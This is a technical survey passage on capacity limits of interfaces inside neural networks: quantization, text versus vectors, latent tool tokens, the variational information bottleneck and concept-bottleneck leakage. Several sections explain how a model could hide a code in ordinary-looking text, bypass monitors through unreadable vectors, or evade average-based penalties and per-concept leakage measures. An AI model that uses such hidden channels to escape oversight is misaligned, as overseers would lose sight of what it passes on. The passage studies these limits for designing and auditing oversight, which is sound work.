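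In *BitNet v2*, Wang, Ma and Wei (2025) kept the rounding on during their tests. They trained models with three-level weights and 8-bit activations, then switched to 4-bit activations for the last 5% of training. The average score over six language tests fell from 58.7% to 58.3% for the largest model (7 billion weights) and from 44.3% to 44.0% for the smallest (400 million). When they also rounded the model's stored keys and values, the vectors that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, to 3 bits, the largest model's score fell to 57.7%.

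Keeping the losses small depends on preparing the model for rounding. Activations contain a few extremely large values, and a grid wide enough to include them leaves few levels for the rest. Wang and colleagues used a fixed rotation to spread these outliers over many values before rounding, and their 4-bit training failed without it. Models trained without rounding lose more accuracy when they are rounded afterward. Wang and colleagues rounded a finished model with 1.3 billion weights using two existing methods, and its average scores were 42.5% and 43.3%, compared with 50.4% for their own model of that size. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), a small model of conventional design fell from an average of 45.2% on eight tests at 16 bits to 34.5% with 4-bit activations, about the score expected from random guessing.

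Results from 2026 are similar at larger scales. The released NVFP4 version of one model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) solved 52.2% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, the same share as the BF16 version. It scored lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work (22.1% against 24.4%), and slightly higher on some other tests. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching a model from 4 to 8 bits late in training, which improved its predictions of text a little but not its test scores.

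None of these models rounds everything, and the exceptions matter more for a capacity limit than the accuracy figures. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model kept 16% of its linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, in BF16. It also used higher precision for the vectors that represent incoming tokens, the final output and the calculations that combine information from different tokens. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) asked whether better rounding methods could make such exceptions unnecessary. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the final training loss, which measures errors in predicting text, was less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 model for a network with 8 billion weights and less than 0.81% above for one with 30 billion. When they rounded every layer of the smaller network, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

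*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger model with vectors of 8,192 values, which would hold 36,864 bits each in NVFP4. Its training loss averaged less than 0.4% above that of comparison runs in BF16. The final 16 of its 108 layers and several other parts were again kept at higher precision. One reason for these exceptions, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), is that NVFP4 turned as many as 40% of the values in some layers of a smaller model into zeros.

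Even the layers that use 4 bits leave a more basic gap, because they round only the numbers entering a multiplication. The results come out with 16 or 32 bits, and residual connections carry these finer values past the next layer without rounding. Rounding the residual path as well is hard because, as *PhaseQuant* (2026) explains, a single coarse grid would have to represent both what the earlier layers have accumulated and the current layer's update, and a small update can be lost in the rounding. *PhaseQuant* therefore uses 8-bit activations in the most sensitive layers and 4-bit ones elsewhere. To get a hard limit from NVFP4, a designer would have to round after the paths join, just as noise would have to be added there.

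Full quantization would at least make a network easier to audit. The possible values in a fully quantized network are the bins, so a measurement of mutual information doesn't depend on the auditor's choice of bin size. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen's *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses such networks to measure mutual information exactly, whereas earlier work relied on estimates.

### Text as a narrow interface

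Text is also a quantized interface, but a far narrower one than the vectors. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 16.97 bits, whatever the model's weights. A thousand tokens can carry about 17,000 bits, roughly as much as one vector of 4,096 values at 4 bits each. If two models communicate only through text, the designer can use the number of tokens to calculate a hard limit on the information they exchange, and can lower that limit by shortening the messages or shrinking the vocabulary.

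A message that used all 17 bits per token would look like gibberish. Messages that have to pass for ordinary prose can carry less hidden information, because most of their tokens are fairly predictable. At the 3 bits per token of the book texts, a normal-looking report of 500 tokens could hide up to about 1,500 bits in its choice of words. Three tokens would be enough to name a bird species. Text therefore has little capacity compared with vectors, but still enough for a hidden code.

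A limit on text is also a poor guide to how much a model can work out before it writes anything. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

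Tokens are an interface only to whoever reads the text. Before Llama-3.1-8B produces each token, it runs the input through 32 layers, and each layer represents each token so far as a vector of 4,096 values with a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits. The model can also store vectors from earlier tokens and reuse them later. An intermediate result can therefore pass from one step of the computation to the next without appearing in the text. The 17-bit limit applies only when a separate model reads the text without access to those vectors.

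### Replacing text with vectors

Processing text takes computing time, so several groups are trying to replace some of it with vectors. *Compressing Sequences in the Latent Embedding Space* (2026) trains an encoder to merge several neighbouring input tokens into one vector, which shortens the input by up to 75% with little loss of performance.

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a search engine. An agent normally receives search results as text. Liu and colleagues replace this text with a fixed number of latent tokens, which are vectors that a second, smaller language model produces and that do not correspond to words.

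They justify this with a comparison of capacities. A text of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V carries at most

n log₂ V

bits. If the agent can use d of the values in each vector, and can distinguish B levels of each value, then m vectors carry up to

m d log₂ B

bits. With only two distinguishable levels per value, a vector needs just 17 usable values to match a token. The formula assumes that every combination of levels can occur and that the agent can tell them all apart, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the usable amount depends on both networks. Kuratov and colleagues' experiment suggests how large it could be. At 4,866 bits, one vector carries as much as 287 tokens at their maximum rate.

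Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model to preserve the agent's behaviour and kept the agent frozen. At each step they compared the probabilities the agent gave to its possible next actions after reading the full text with those it gave after receiving the vectors, and penalized the difference. They tested two pairs of models on four sets of questions that require web searches. The number of tokens the agent processed fell by 70–89%, and the running time fell by 24–56%.

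The answers also became more accurate in all eight combinations of model and question set. For three of these combinations, the table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Agent and question set | Full text | Latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Natural Questions | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, HotpotQA | 11.0 | 25.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, TriviaQA | 41.5 | 51.5 |

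The agents started with fairly low scores, and much of the gain probably comes from filtering. The smaller model receives the question and the agent's current reasoning, so it can leave out irrelevant search results. When Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of compressor to reproduce the search results word for word, GLM-4.7-Flash did worse on Natural Questions than with the full text.

The number of vectors made a modest difference. On Natural Questions, GLM-4.7-Flash had an F1 score of 26.1 with the full text, 26.3 with 8 vectors and 31.5 with 128. (F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.) Eight vectors matched the full text on this test, so the useful content of the search results may amount to very few bits. The interface nonetheless gives the smaller model 128 vectors, each with thousands of bits of nominal capacity, and the training doesn't penalize information that the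 agent doesn't need.

The change also removes a point where people could check what passes. A monitor can read search results or a written summary of them, but Liu and colleagues' vectors have no translation back into text. Compressing vectors further can also do harm when the exact words matter. Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AURORA-LM* that a compact representation loses distinctions needed to recover wording and word order, so they keep their text generator's vectors wide. Designers who want the speed of vectors and a limit closer to that of text could instead make the sender choose each vector from a finite codebook.

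## The variational information bottleneck on image classification

Rounding and fixed noise limit an interface regardless of which information is useful to the second module. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) instead adds a penalty to the training loss for the information a network passes on, so training determines which information is worth sending.

Let X be an image, Y its class, and Z the vector that passes from the first part of a classifier, the encoder, to the second part, the decoder. The designer wants Z to reveal as much as possible about the class while revealing at most I_c bits about the image:

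maximize I(Z; Y) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ I_c.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed this problem in 1999 under the name information bottleneck. A budget of this kind is hard to enforce during training, so researchers usually replace it with a price β for each bit:

maximize I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z).

At β = 0 information is free, and a higher β makes the network send less.

### Two bounds that make the problem trainable

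Calculating either term exactly requires knowing how often each Z occurs across all possible images. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues replaced both terms with bounds that a network can compute from its training examples.

The information about the image is the average of

log₂ p(z|x) − log₂ p(z),

where p(z|x) is the probability density with which the encoder sends z for image x, and p(z) is the density of z over all images. The encoder specifies the first, but the second is out of reach. Alemi and colleagues put a reference distribution r(z) in its place. On average, no distribution gives a higher log-probability to a set of samples than the one they came from, so this swap can only increase the result:

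I(X; Z) ≤ average over x of KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the encoder's distribution for one image is from the reference. Its average over images is the rate. The rate exceeds the true information by KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)], so a poorly chosen reference can only make the interface look more informative than it is.

The information about the class is H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The decoder gives each class a probability q(y|z), and its average loss, −log₂ q(y|z), cannot be lower than the uncertainty H(Y|Z) that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. Hence

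I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log₂ q(y|z).

The data determine H(Y), so raising this bound amounts to ordinary training of a classifier. Put together, the two bounds give a loss that the network minimizes over its training images:

average of −log₂ q(y|z) + β KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

The derivation assumes that Z depends on the class only through the image. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (Wieczorek and Roth, 2020) shows that the bound on I(Z; Y) holds without this assumption, as long as the decoder receives information about the image only through Z.

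For each of the K values in Z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the value it sends is a random draw from the Gaussian they describe. Random draws cause a problem for training, which has to trace how a small change in each weight affects the loss. The usual solution is to draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian and compute

z = μ + σε.

The randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the weights, and z changes smoothly with μ and σ. Alemi and colleagues used a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each value in z as r(z).

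### The price of one value

With this reference, sending one value costs

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / ln 2

bits. A value with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing, and it also carries nothing, because it looks the same for every image. The cost rises when the mean moves away from zero or the noise shrinks.

If the noise variance σ² is 0.01 and the squared mean is 0.99, the first three terms cancel, leaving ½ log₂ 100, or 3.32 bits. This equals log₂ 10, enough for ten equally common classes. It is also the capacity of a Gaussian channel with the same signal-to-noise ratio, ½ log₂(1 + 0.99/0.01). But if the channel were used only once per message, with ten evenly spaced levels at this average power, the decoder would still misread about 7.5% of messages.

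The penalty and the capacity are equal here because the total power of the signal and noise is 1, which matches the variance of the reference distribution. With a squared mean of 3.99 and the same noise, the penalty would be 5.49 bits, while the channel's capacity at that signal-to-noise ratio would be 4.32 bits.

### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

Alemi and colleagues first tested VIB on the MNIST digits. Their encoder produced 256 noisy values, and the decoder was a single linear layer. At β = 0.001 the network misclassified 1.13% of the test images, compared with 1.38% for a similar network without a bottleneck and 1.34% with dropout. The gains were modest, and MNIST was already an easy benchmark in 2016. A rival method had already reached 1.17% in its inventors' tests.

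The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits. When β rose above about 0.01, the rate fell below log₂ 10 (about 3.3 bits) and the error rose sharply, because the interface could no longer distinguish ten classes. Telling 10,000 test images apart takes 13.3 bits, so 10 bits is too few to identify every image, while 100 bits is more than enough.

In a second version with only two values, the noise made the vectors for images of the same digit overlap. At β = 0.1 the network still classified well, but it would have been hard to tell which image had produced a given vector.

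ImageNet is a harder test, with about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Alemi and colleagues started with a trained network that classified 80.4% of the validation images correctly. They took the 1,536 values it computed just before its final layer and trained a new classifier on them, with an interface of 1,024 noisy values.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.4% | no noisy interface |
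| New classifier without noise | 78.75% | no noisy interface |
| New classifier, β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
| New classifier, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

The network with the bottleneck was therefore 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the original network, but more accurate than the same classifier without an information penalty. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes 10 bits, which leaves 35 for other information about the image. Twenty bits are enough to distinguish a million photographs, so both rates in the table overestimate the information that passed for the training images. The rates describe how finely the encoder could have distinguished images if there had been more of them.

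Alemi and colleagues also found that VIB protected against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They tried to get 30 ImageNet photographs classified as soccer balls. The attack succeeded every time against the two networks without a bottleneck, but only 17 times against the VIB classifier, where it needed changes almost seven times as large as those that fooled the new classifier without noise. The VIB classifier also mislabeled the other 13 photographs, but not as soccer balls.

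Most of this protection turned out to be an artifact of weak attacks. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) allowed changes to MNIST images large enough to turn every image solid gray. No classifier can beat random guessing on solid gray images, yet the VIB models appeared to, so the attack was evidently missing changes that would have worked. A stronger attack, restarted from many random points, reduced the VIB models' accuracy to zero with smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, a related method kept up to 15.8% accuracy under the strongest attacks, but the result varied a lot between training runs.

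They also built a toy problem in which one number always reveals the class and a second indicates the correct class 90% of the time. One bit is enough for perfect classification, and the first number is much harder for an attacker to change. Despite its penalty on the number of bits, the VIB classifier relied partly on the second number, which made it easy to fool.

### Bottlenecks in large models

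Classical information bottleneck methods are difficult to apply directly to large language models, according to *FlowNIB* (2025). Several recent designs attach VIB to one part of a larger system. *VIB-AVSR* (2026) places VIB modules on the audio vectors inside a speech recognizer built on a Llama language model. The recognizer's video and text inputs bypass these modules, so the penalty applies only to information from the audio. *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) filters the intermediate values in a robot controller's decoder but not the controller's representation of the scene. *VIB-Probe* (2026) puts the bottleneck in a probe used to detect signs of hallucination in a vision-language model, so it limits what the probe extracts, not what the model's own layers pass to one another.

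*Token Communication in the Era of Large Models* (2025) applies the same upper bound to tokens sent over a communication link. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) applies the information bottleneck to a language model's written reasoning to shorten it. The model can still see the question when it answers, so the paper rewards I(Y; Z | X), the information about the answer that the reasoning adds beyond what the question already provides.

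Image generation gives clearer figures on how the number of bits affects quality. In *Unified Latents (UL)*, Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to turn a 512 × 512 pixel picture into 32,768 noisy values, and a decoder to rebuild the picture from them. As in VIB, the loss balances the quality of the result against the information in the values. They then trained a separate model to generate new values, which the decoder turned into new pictures. The table uses FID, which measures how much two collections of images differ statistically. Lower scores are better.

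| Bits per picture | FID of rebuilt pictures | FID of new pictures, small generator | FID of new pictures, medium generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 15,500 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 30,400 | 0.27 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

Using fewer bits made the reconstructed images worse, and fine details such as small text disappeared first. But the small generator did best with the fewest bits, because it had less to learn. The method's main drawback was that its decoder takes about ten times as much computing time as the kind most similar systems use.

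### Why the limit is soft

The ImageNet classifier used 1,024 values whether its rate was 45 bits or over 10,000, and only β differed. The encoder sets its own noise, so the architecture doesn't limit the rate. Alemi and colleagues observed that the noise shrank towards zero as β did. Learned noise can shrink to zero even with a penalty. When Heek and colleagues let their encoder learn noise on top of a fixed amount, the learned part quickly fell to zero and the model became unstable.

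The rate is also an average over the training images. Suppose a network uses 10 bits on 999 images out of 1,000 and 5,000 bits on the other one. Its average rate is about 15 bits, only 5 more than if it used 10 on every image. With 256 values, the encoder could send the 5,000 bits by reducing the noise on that image to about a millionth of the signal's size, which a 32-bit float can still represent.

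Training might even encourage such a message. At β = 0.001, a 5,000-bit message adds 5 bits to the total loss, which equals the prediction loss from giving the correct class a probability of 1 in 32. If the network would otherwise give the rare image's correct class a lower probability than that, and the long message would fix the mistake, sending it lowers the total loss.

Training never applies the KL penalty to images unlike the training data. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained a VIB classifier on small pictures of clothing and calculated the KL divergence for individual images. A handwritten digit had a higher divergence than a test picture of clothing about 93% of the time, and an upside-down picture of clothing had a higher one than an upright picture about 90% of the time. They proposed using the divergence to detect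 unfamiliar inputs. For a capacity limit, the result means that the average divergence on familiar images is a poor guide to the divergence on an unfamiliar one. A high divergence doesn't prove that the decoder can read that many bits, since the encoder may only have produced a vector far from the reference, but the training penalty doesn't rule it out.

Engineers can also remove the limit unintentionally by running a model without its noise, which makes the capacity unlimited again. Alemi and colleagues tested their MNIST models in a "mean mode" that sets every σ to zero and found no noticeable difference in their results. Korshunova and colleagues did find differences under attack between models run with and without noise, so test results from one mode don't reliably apply to a system that runs in the other.

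When Alemi and colleagues left the noise on in their adversarial tests, they averaged the decoder's predictions over 12 draws for each image. The rate accounts for only one draw. For the value with a noise variance of 0.01, averaging 12 draws would raise the available information from 3.32 bits to 5.1.

### Setting the number of bits

Choosing β doesn't set the number of bits. Xu and Durrett (2018), in *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders*, trained models that compress a sentence into a noisy vector and rebuild it, using a KL penalty like that of VIB. With the same weight on the penalty, an encoder with one layer used 4.9 bits per sentence and an encoder with three layers used none. This failure, in which the model learns not to use its interface, is known as posterior collapse. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) describes an interface that guarantees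 a minimum rate, for example by giving the encoder and the reference different fixed variances. This prevents collapse but doesn't set a maximum rate, as a capacity limit would.

For classification there is a more basic objection. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, considered tasks where each image has exactly one correct class, as in most image datasets. By the data processing inequality, Z cannot reveal more about the class than about the image. Therefore

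I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z; Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

for any β between 0 and 1. An interface that passes on the class and nothing else reaches this maximum. It is an optimal solution at β = 0.1 and equally at β = 0.9, so changing the price within this range doesn't change the best number of bits. For ten equally common classes that number is always 3.32. Above β = 1 the best choice is to send nothing.

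A designer who wants exactly 2 bits therefore cannot get them by adjusting β. Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST with an interface of two noisy values. They obtained only three kinds of solution, which carried about 11.5 bits with no penalty, about 3.3 bits with a moderate one, and zero bits with a strong one. The information fell to zero at β ≈ 0.45 rather than 1, probably because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. This may also explain the gradual decline in rate that Alemi and colleagues saw on MNIST. Their encoder could only send Gaussians, and their rate is an upper bound on the information, whereas the theorem concerns the information itself.

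Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed penalizing the square of the information instead:

maximize I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)².

Each additional bit then adds more to the penalty than the one before, and every β has a single best number of bits. On MNIST, increasing β gradually reduced the number of clusters of digits from ten to six, three and one. The clusters had little to do with how the digits look. In one run with three clusters, the first held only 1s, the second only 7s, and the third all the other digits. Another interface could use the same number of bits by sometimes sending the exact class and otherwise sending a blank. As in the toy problem of Korshunova and colleagues, controlling the amount of information does not determine which information is sent.

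A designer can also go back to the original budget and let training find the price. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, used VIB on a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real examples from the output of another network, the generator. A discriminator that is always right gives the generator little to learn from. Distinguishing two equally common cases perfectly takes 1 bit, so a budget below 1 bit forces some mistakes. After each training step, they updated the price by

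β ← max(0, β + α (rate − I_c)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises whenever the network exceeds its budget and falls when it has bits to spare.

This controls the rate much more directly than a fixed β, but the rate in the formula is still an average over training examples. A rare message of 5,000 bits would fit the budget if other messages were slightly shorter. Peng and colleagues also trained the generator on the discriminator's response to the mean, without noise, so the budget didn't limit the feedback the generator received.

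### Encoders with a fixed rate

The inequality behind VIB gives a hard limit on capacity if KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] is at most R bits for every possible input and every setting of the weights, rather than only on average. The average KL is then at most R for any distribution of inputs, so the capacity cannot exceed R.

One way to guarantee this is to fix the noise and normalize the means. For example, if 16 values each have a noise variance of ½ and their means are rescaled so that the squares add up to 8, the KL term is exactly 8 bits for every input. This equals the capacity of 16 values whose noise is as strong as their signal. The encoder can choose the direction of the mean vector but not its length. Because the KL term is constant, penalizing it would have no effect on training, so the designer can leave the penalty out. The usual conditions for a hard limit still apply, including fresh noise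 for each use and no path around the interface.

Xu and Durrett built a version of this for sentences. Their encoder maps each sentence to a point on a sphere, and noise with a fixed concentration κ scatters the vector around that point. The KL cost depends only on κ and the number of dimensions. They found that fixing κ was more robust than learning it. *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018) uses the same distribution but lets training adjust κ, which makes the limit soft again.

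In the strictest test, the decoder had to rebuild newspaper sentences from the vector alone. The spherical model had a perplexity of 262, compared with 379 for a Gaussian model with learned noise. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Part of the improvement must come from the spherical model's larger number of bits, 26.8 per sentence compared with 9.1 for the Gaussian model. But the Gaussian model could have used more bits than it did, whereas 26.8 is a limit for the spherical model that further training cannot raise.

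Fixing the noise in an interface does not limit its capacity unless the signal is also restricted. The network that passed about 11.5 bits through two values in Kolchinsky and colleagues' MNIST test had noise with a fixed variance of 1. Wieczorek and Roth explain why fixing the noise changes so little when the image and the target are jointly Gaussian. In that case, an optimal encoder can always have noise of variance 1, and how strongly it scales the signal sets the trade-off between compression and prediction.

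Shao, Mao and Zhang (2021), in *Learning Task-Oriented Communication for Edge Inference*, restricted both. They split an image classifier between a small device and a server, connected by a noisy radio link. A tanh function keeps every transmitted value between −1 and 1, and training cannot alter the noise. In a real device, the noise would come from the radio link, so nobody could switch it off for testing.

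A limit on the size of each value is stricter than a limit on average power, and it gives a lower capacity. The formula that Shao and colleagues use for an upper bound is the smaller of

log₂(1 + √(2P/(πeN))) and ½ log₂(1 + P/N),

where P is the highest power a value can have and N is the power of the noise. At P/N = 10, the first expression gives 1.34 bits per value and the second 1.73. Two values are therefore too few to name ten classes reliably, and three may be enough. At P/N = 100, each value can carry at most 2.55 bits.

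They also kept the VIB penalty, but used it to determine how many values the task needs. Their reference distribution favors values close to zero, so training pushes the less useful values towards zero, and the algorithm then deletes them permanently. At P/N = 10, each deletion lowers the hard limit by 1.34 bits. The noise and the tanh function enforce the limit on the values that remain.

Heek and colleagues also got better results for pictures with fixed noise than with learned noise. At nearly the same number of bits, their small generator had an FID of 1.54 with fixed noise and 1.81 when the encoder learned the variance. Their algorithm doesn't clip or normalize the encoder's output, so the penalty only keeps the average at 15,500 bits per picture. If they normalized the 32,768 values to an average power of 1, the capacity would be about 118,000 bits, more than seven times the measured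 rate. Lowering this limit to 15,500 bits would require more noise or fewer values, and either change could make the pictures worse.

A designer who prefers to let the encoder learn its noise could instead check every message as the system runs. A program outside the network could use the encoder's means and variances to calculate each message's KL divergence from the reference distribution, draw the noise itself, and replace any message above R bits with a random vector from that distribution. The capacity would then be at most R bits, whatever the encoder had learned. Accuracy would fall mainly on unusual inputs. In the clothing experiment, one of the images with a high KL divergence was a handbag with an exceptionally long handle, which the network had confidently recognized as a handbag.

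## Information penalties in concept bottleneck models

The variational information bottleneck penalizes a network for every bit of information it passes on about the image. A concept bottleneck model should pass on some of that information, since a score labelled "black wing" is meant to indicate whether the wing is black. A penalty suited to such a model would apply only to information beyond the label.

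Ordinary accuracy tests don't show how much of this extra information a model uses. For *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Both models predicted the concepts and the classes almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. They had given concept accuracy a tenth as much weight when training the model that lost accuracy.

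### A price on what the label leaves out

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard design has no real bottleneck, because training only requires each score to predict its concept. The paper's Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model also requires each score to be predictable from the concept label alone.

Let X be the image, C the true value of one concept, and Z the value that the model passes on for it. Since Z depends on C only through the image, the information in Z splits into two parts:

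I(X; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C).

I(C; Z) is the information Z contains about the concept, which the designer wants. I(X; Z | C) is the information Z adds about the image once the concept is known. VIB would penalize the sum of the two, while Almudévar and colleagues penalize only the second term.

As in VIB, they replace a distribution that nobody can compute with a reference distribution, which gives an upper bound. Here the reference depends on the label:

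I(X; Z | C) ≤ average of KL[p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c)].

Both distributions are Gaussians with a variance of 1, and training cannot change this noise. The reference is centered on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. Because the variances are equal, the KL divergence reduces to a squared error,

½ (μ − m)² / ln 2 bits,

where μ is the mean that the encoder outputs and m is 3 or −3. An encoder that outputs 3.5 where the label calls for 3 pays 0.18 bits. The full training loss adds up the class error, the concept error and this penalty, which has a weight γ.

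An encoder that complies perfectly sends only 3 or −3, plus noise. If the concept is present in half of the images, the receiver gets 0.99 bits per value, because noise of this size rarely makes a 3 look like a −3.

The encoder could send more information through the same noise by using other values. If the signal power stays at 9, the Gaussian formula allows ½ log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits. This limit is soft because only the penalty keeps the power at 9. With values ten times as large, the capacity would be 4.9 bits per concept. A designer could make the limit hard by clipping each mean to the range from −3 to 3 before adding the noise. The bound that Shao and colleagues used for signals of limited size then gives at most 1.29 bits.

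Fixed targets also make corrections simpler. In an ordinary model with real-valued scores, someone who wants to change a concept to "yes" has to decide which score means yes. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores the model had produced for that concept, and the 5th percentile for "no". In the minimal model, the score is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no".

### What the penalty removed and what it cost

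Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on five datasets, each time leaving useful facts off the list of concepts. In one of them, MPI3D, the model had to identify an object's shape from synthetic images with seven known properties. The concepts included the object's colour and size but not its horizontal position. The researchers had filtered the images so that the concepts and the horizontal position together determined the shape. They also left out the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the shape.

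The leakage measurement used two classifiers trained to guess an omitted fact, such as the horizontal position. One received only the true concepts, and the other also received the values from the model's interface. The leakage score is how much the extra values reduced uncertainty about the fact, as a percentage of the fact's entropy. Each table cell gives the average leakage of task-related facts, followed by the model's accuracy on its main task.

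| Dataset | No penalty | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.9% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

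On MPI3D, the strict penalty removed all the measured leakage and three quarters of the accuracy. A better penalty could hardly have avoided this loss, because the concepts alone contain little information about the shape. Two other models, which pass on only yes-or-no concept values, reached 24.2% accuracy.

The penalty removed information that didn't help with the task. Without it, the model's interface on MPI3D reduced uncertainty about the vertical position by 7.4%. Even the weakest penalty brought this to zero, since sending the position increased the penalty without improving task performance. The model still predicted the concepts well. On CUB, it got 96.3% of them right without the penalty and 95.8% with the strictest version.

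The results on CIFAR-10 are very different, with almost as much leakage under the strict penalty as without one. Part of the reason may be that Almudévar and colleagues used a weaker penalty there, setting γ to 0.5 for the strictest runs, compared with 5 on MPI3D. They also say that removing leakage completely remains difficult on datasets with very varied images.

The squared error itself may leave some leakage behind. If the encoder can't tell for certain whether a concept is present, the value that minimizes its expected penalty is

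3(2p − 1),

where p is the probability that the concept is present. A network that is 90% sure should therefore send 2.4, and one that is completely unsure should send 0. These in-between values tell the receiver how clear the evidence was, which can depend on other things in the image. On MPI3D and Shapes3D the models predicted every concept correctly, so there was little uncertainty to reveal. On CIFAR-10 they got only about 85% right. Even an encoder that minimized the penalty perfectly would then pass on more than the label.

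### What the leakage scores can miss

On Shapes3D, the model trained with the weak penalty had a leakage score of only 2.5%, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. It identified every shape, while models restricted to the concepts identified only about 30%, so a lot of information about the shape must have passed through the interface.

The score could miss this information because it covers only particular omitted facts, one at a time. On Shapes3D these were the floor colour and the wall colour, which together with the concepts determine the shape. The encoder can recognize the shape in the image and send that without sending either colour. Similarly, whether two coins landed on the same side is a full bit of information, but it reveals nothing about either coin alone.

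The scores also depend on how well the trained classifiers can read the interface. If a classifier fails to learn a code that the model's own second half has learned, the leakage will appear to be zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, examined this kind of measurement on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage themselves. Their measure is

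I(Y; Z | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Z, C),

the information that the interface provides about the class Y to someone who already knows the concepts. This would register a shape code on Shapes3D, where Y is the shape. As before, one trained classifier supplies an estimate of each term.

The estimates generally fell, as expected, when Makonnen and colleagues reduced the true leakage. But the size of the estimates depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which mutual information cannot be. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable of the three types they tried. An estimate can therefore be good enough for comparing two models but not for showing that nothing leaks.

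Parisini and colleagues estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points instead of training classifiers. For each concept, they compare how much information the model's score carries about the class with how much the true concept carries. Across models trained on CUB, this measure correlated at 0.72 with the accuracy the models lost when the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true concepts. But the measure is calculated one concept at a time, so a code spread thinly over many concepts would be difficult to detect. Suppose an encoder with unit noise shifts each of 112 values by about 0.32 from its target of 3 or −3. Each value then carries less than 0.07 bits of hidden information, but all of them together can carry 7.7 bits, enough to identify one of 200 bird species.

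The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues does count such a code. The shifts would add 8.1 bits in total. Whether the model still learns the code depends on γ and on how much the code improves the predictions.

### A penalty that came with higher accuracy

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that an information penalty can improve accuracy. On CUB, it raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model with real-valued concepts from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, a collection of photographs in 32 classes, it raised the accuracy of the same kind of model from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On AwA2, accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others.

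Their objective penalizes I(X; Z), all the information the concept scores contain about the image, and relies on the other parts of the loss to preserve what the scores should contain. They turned this objective into a training loss in two ways. One adds β times an estimate of I(X; Z) to the class error and the concept error. The estimate compares how likely the scores are given their own image with how likely they are given other images drawn at random.

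The alternative version uses a bound instead of an estimate:

class error + (1 − β) (concept error − entropy of the scores).

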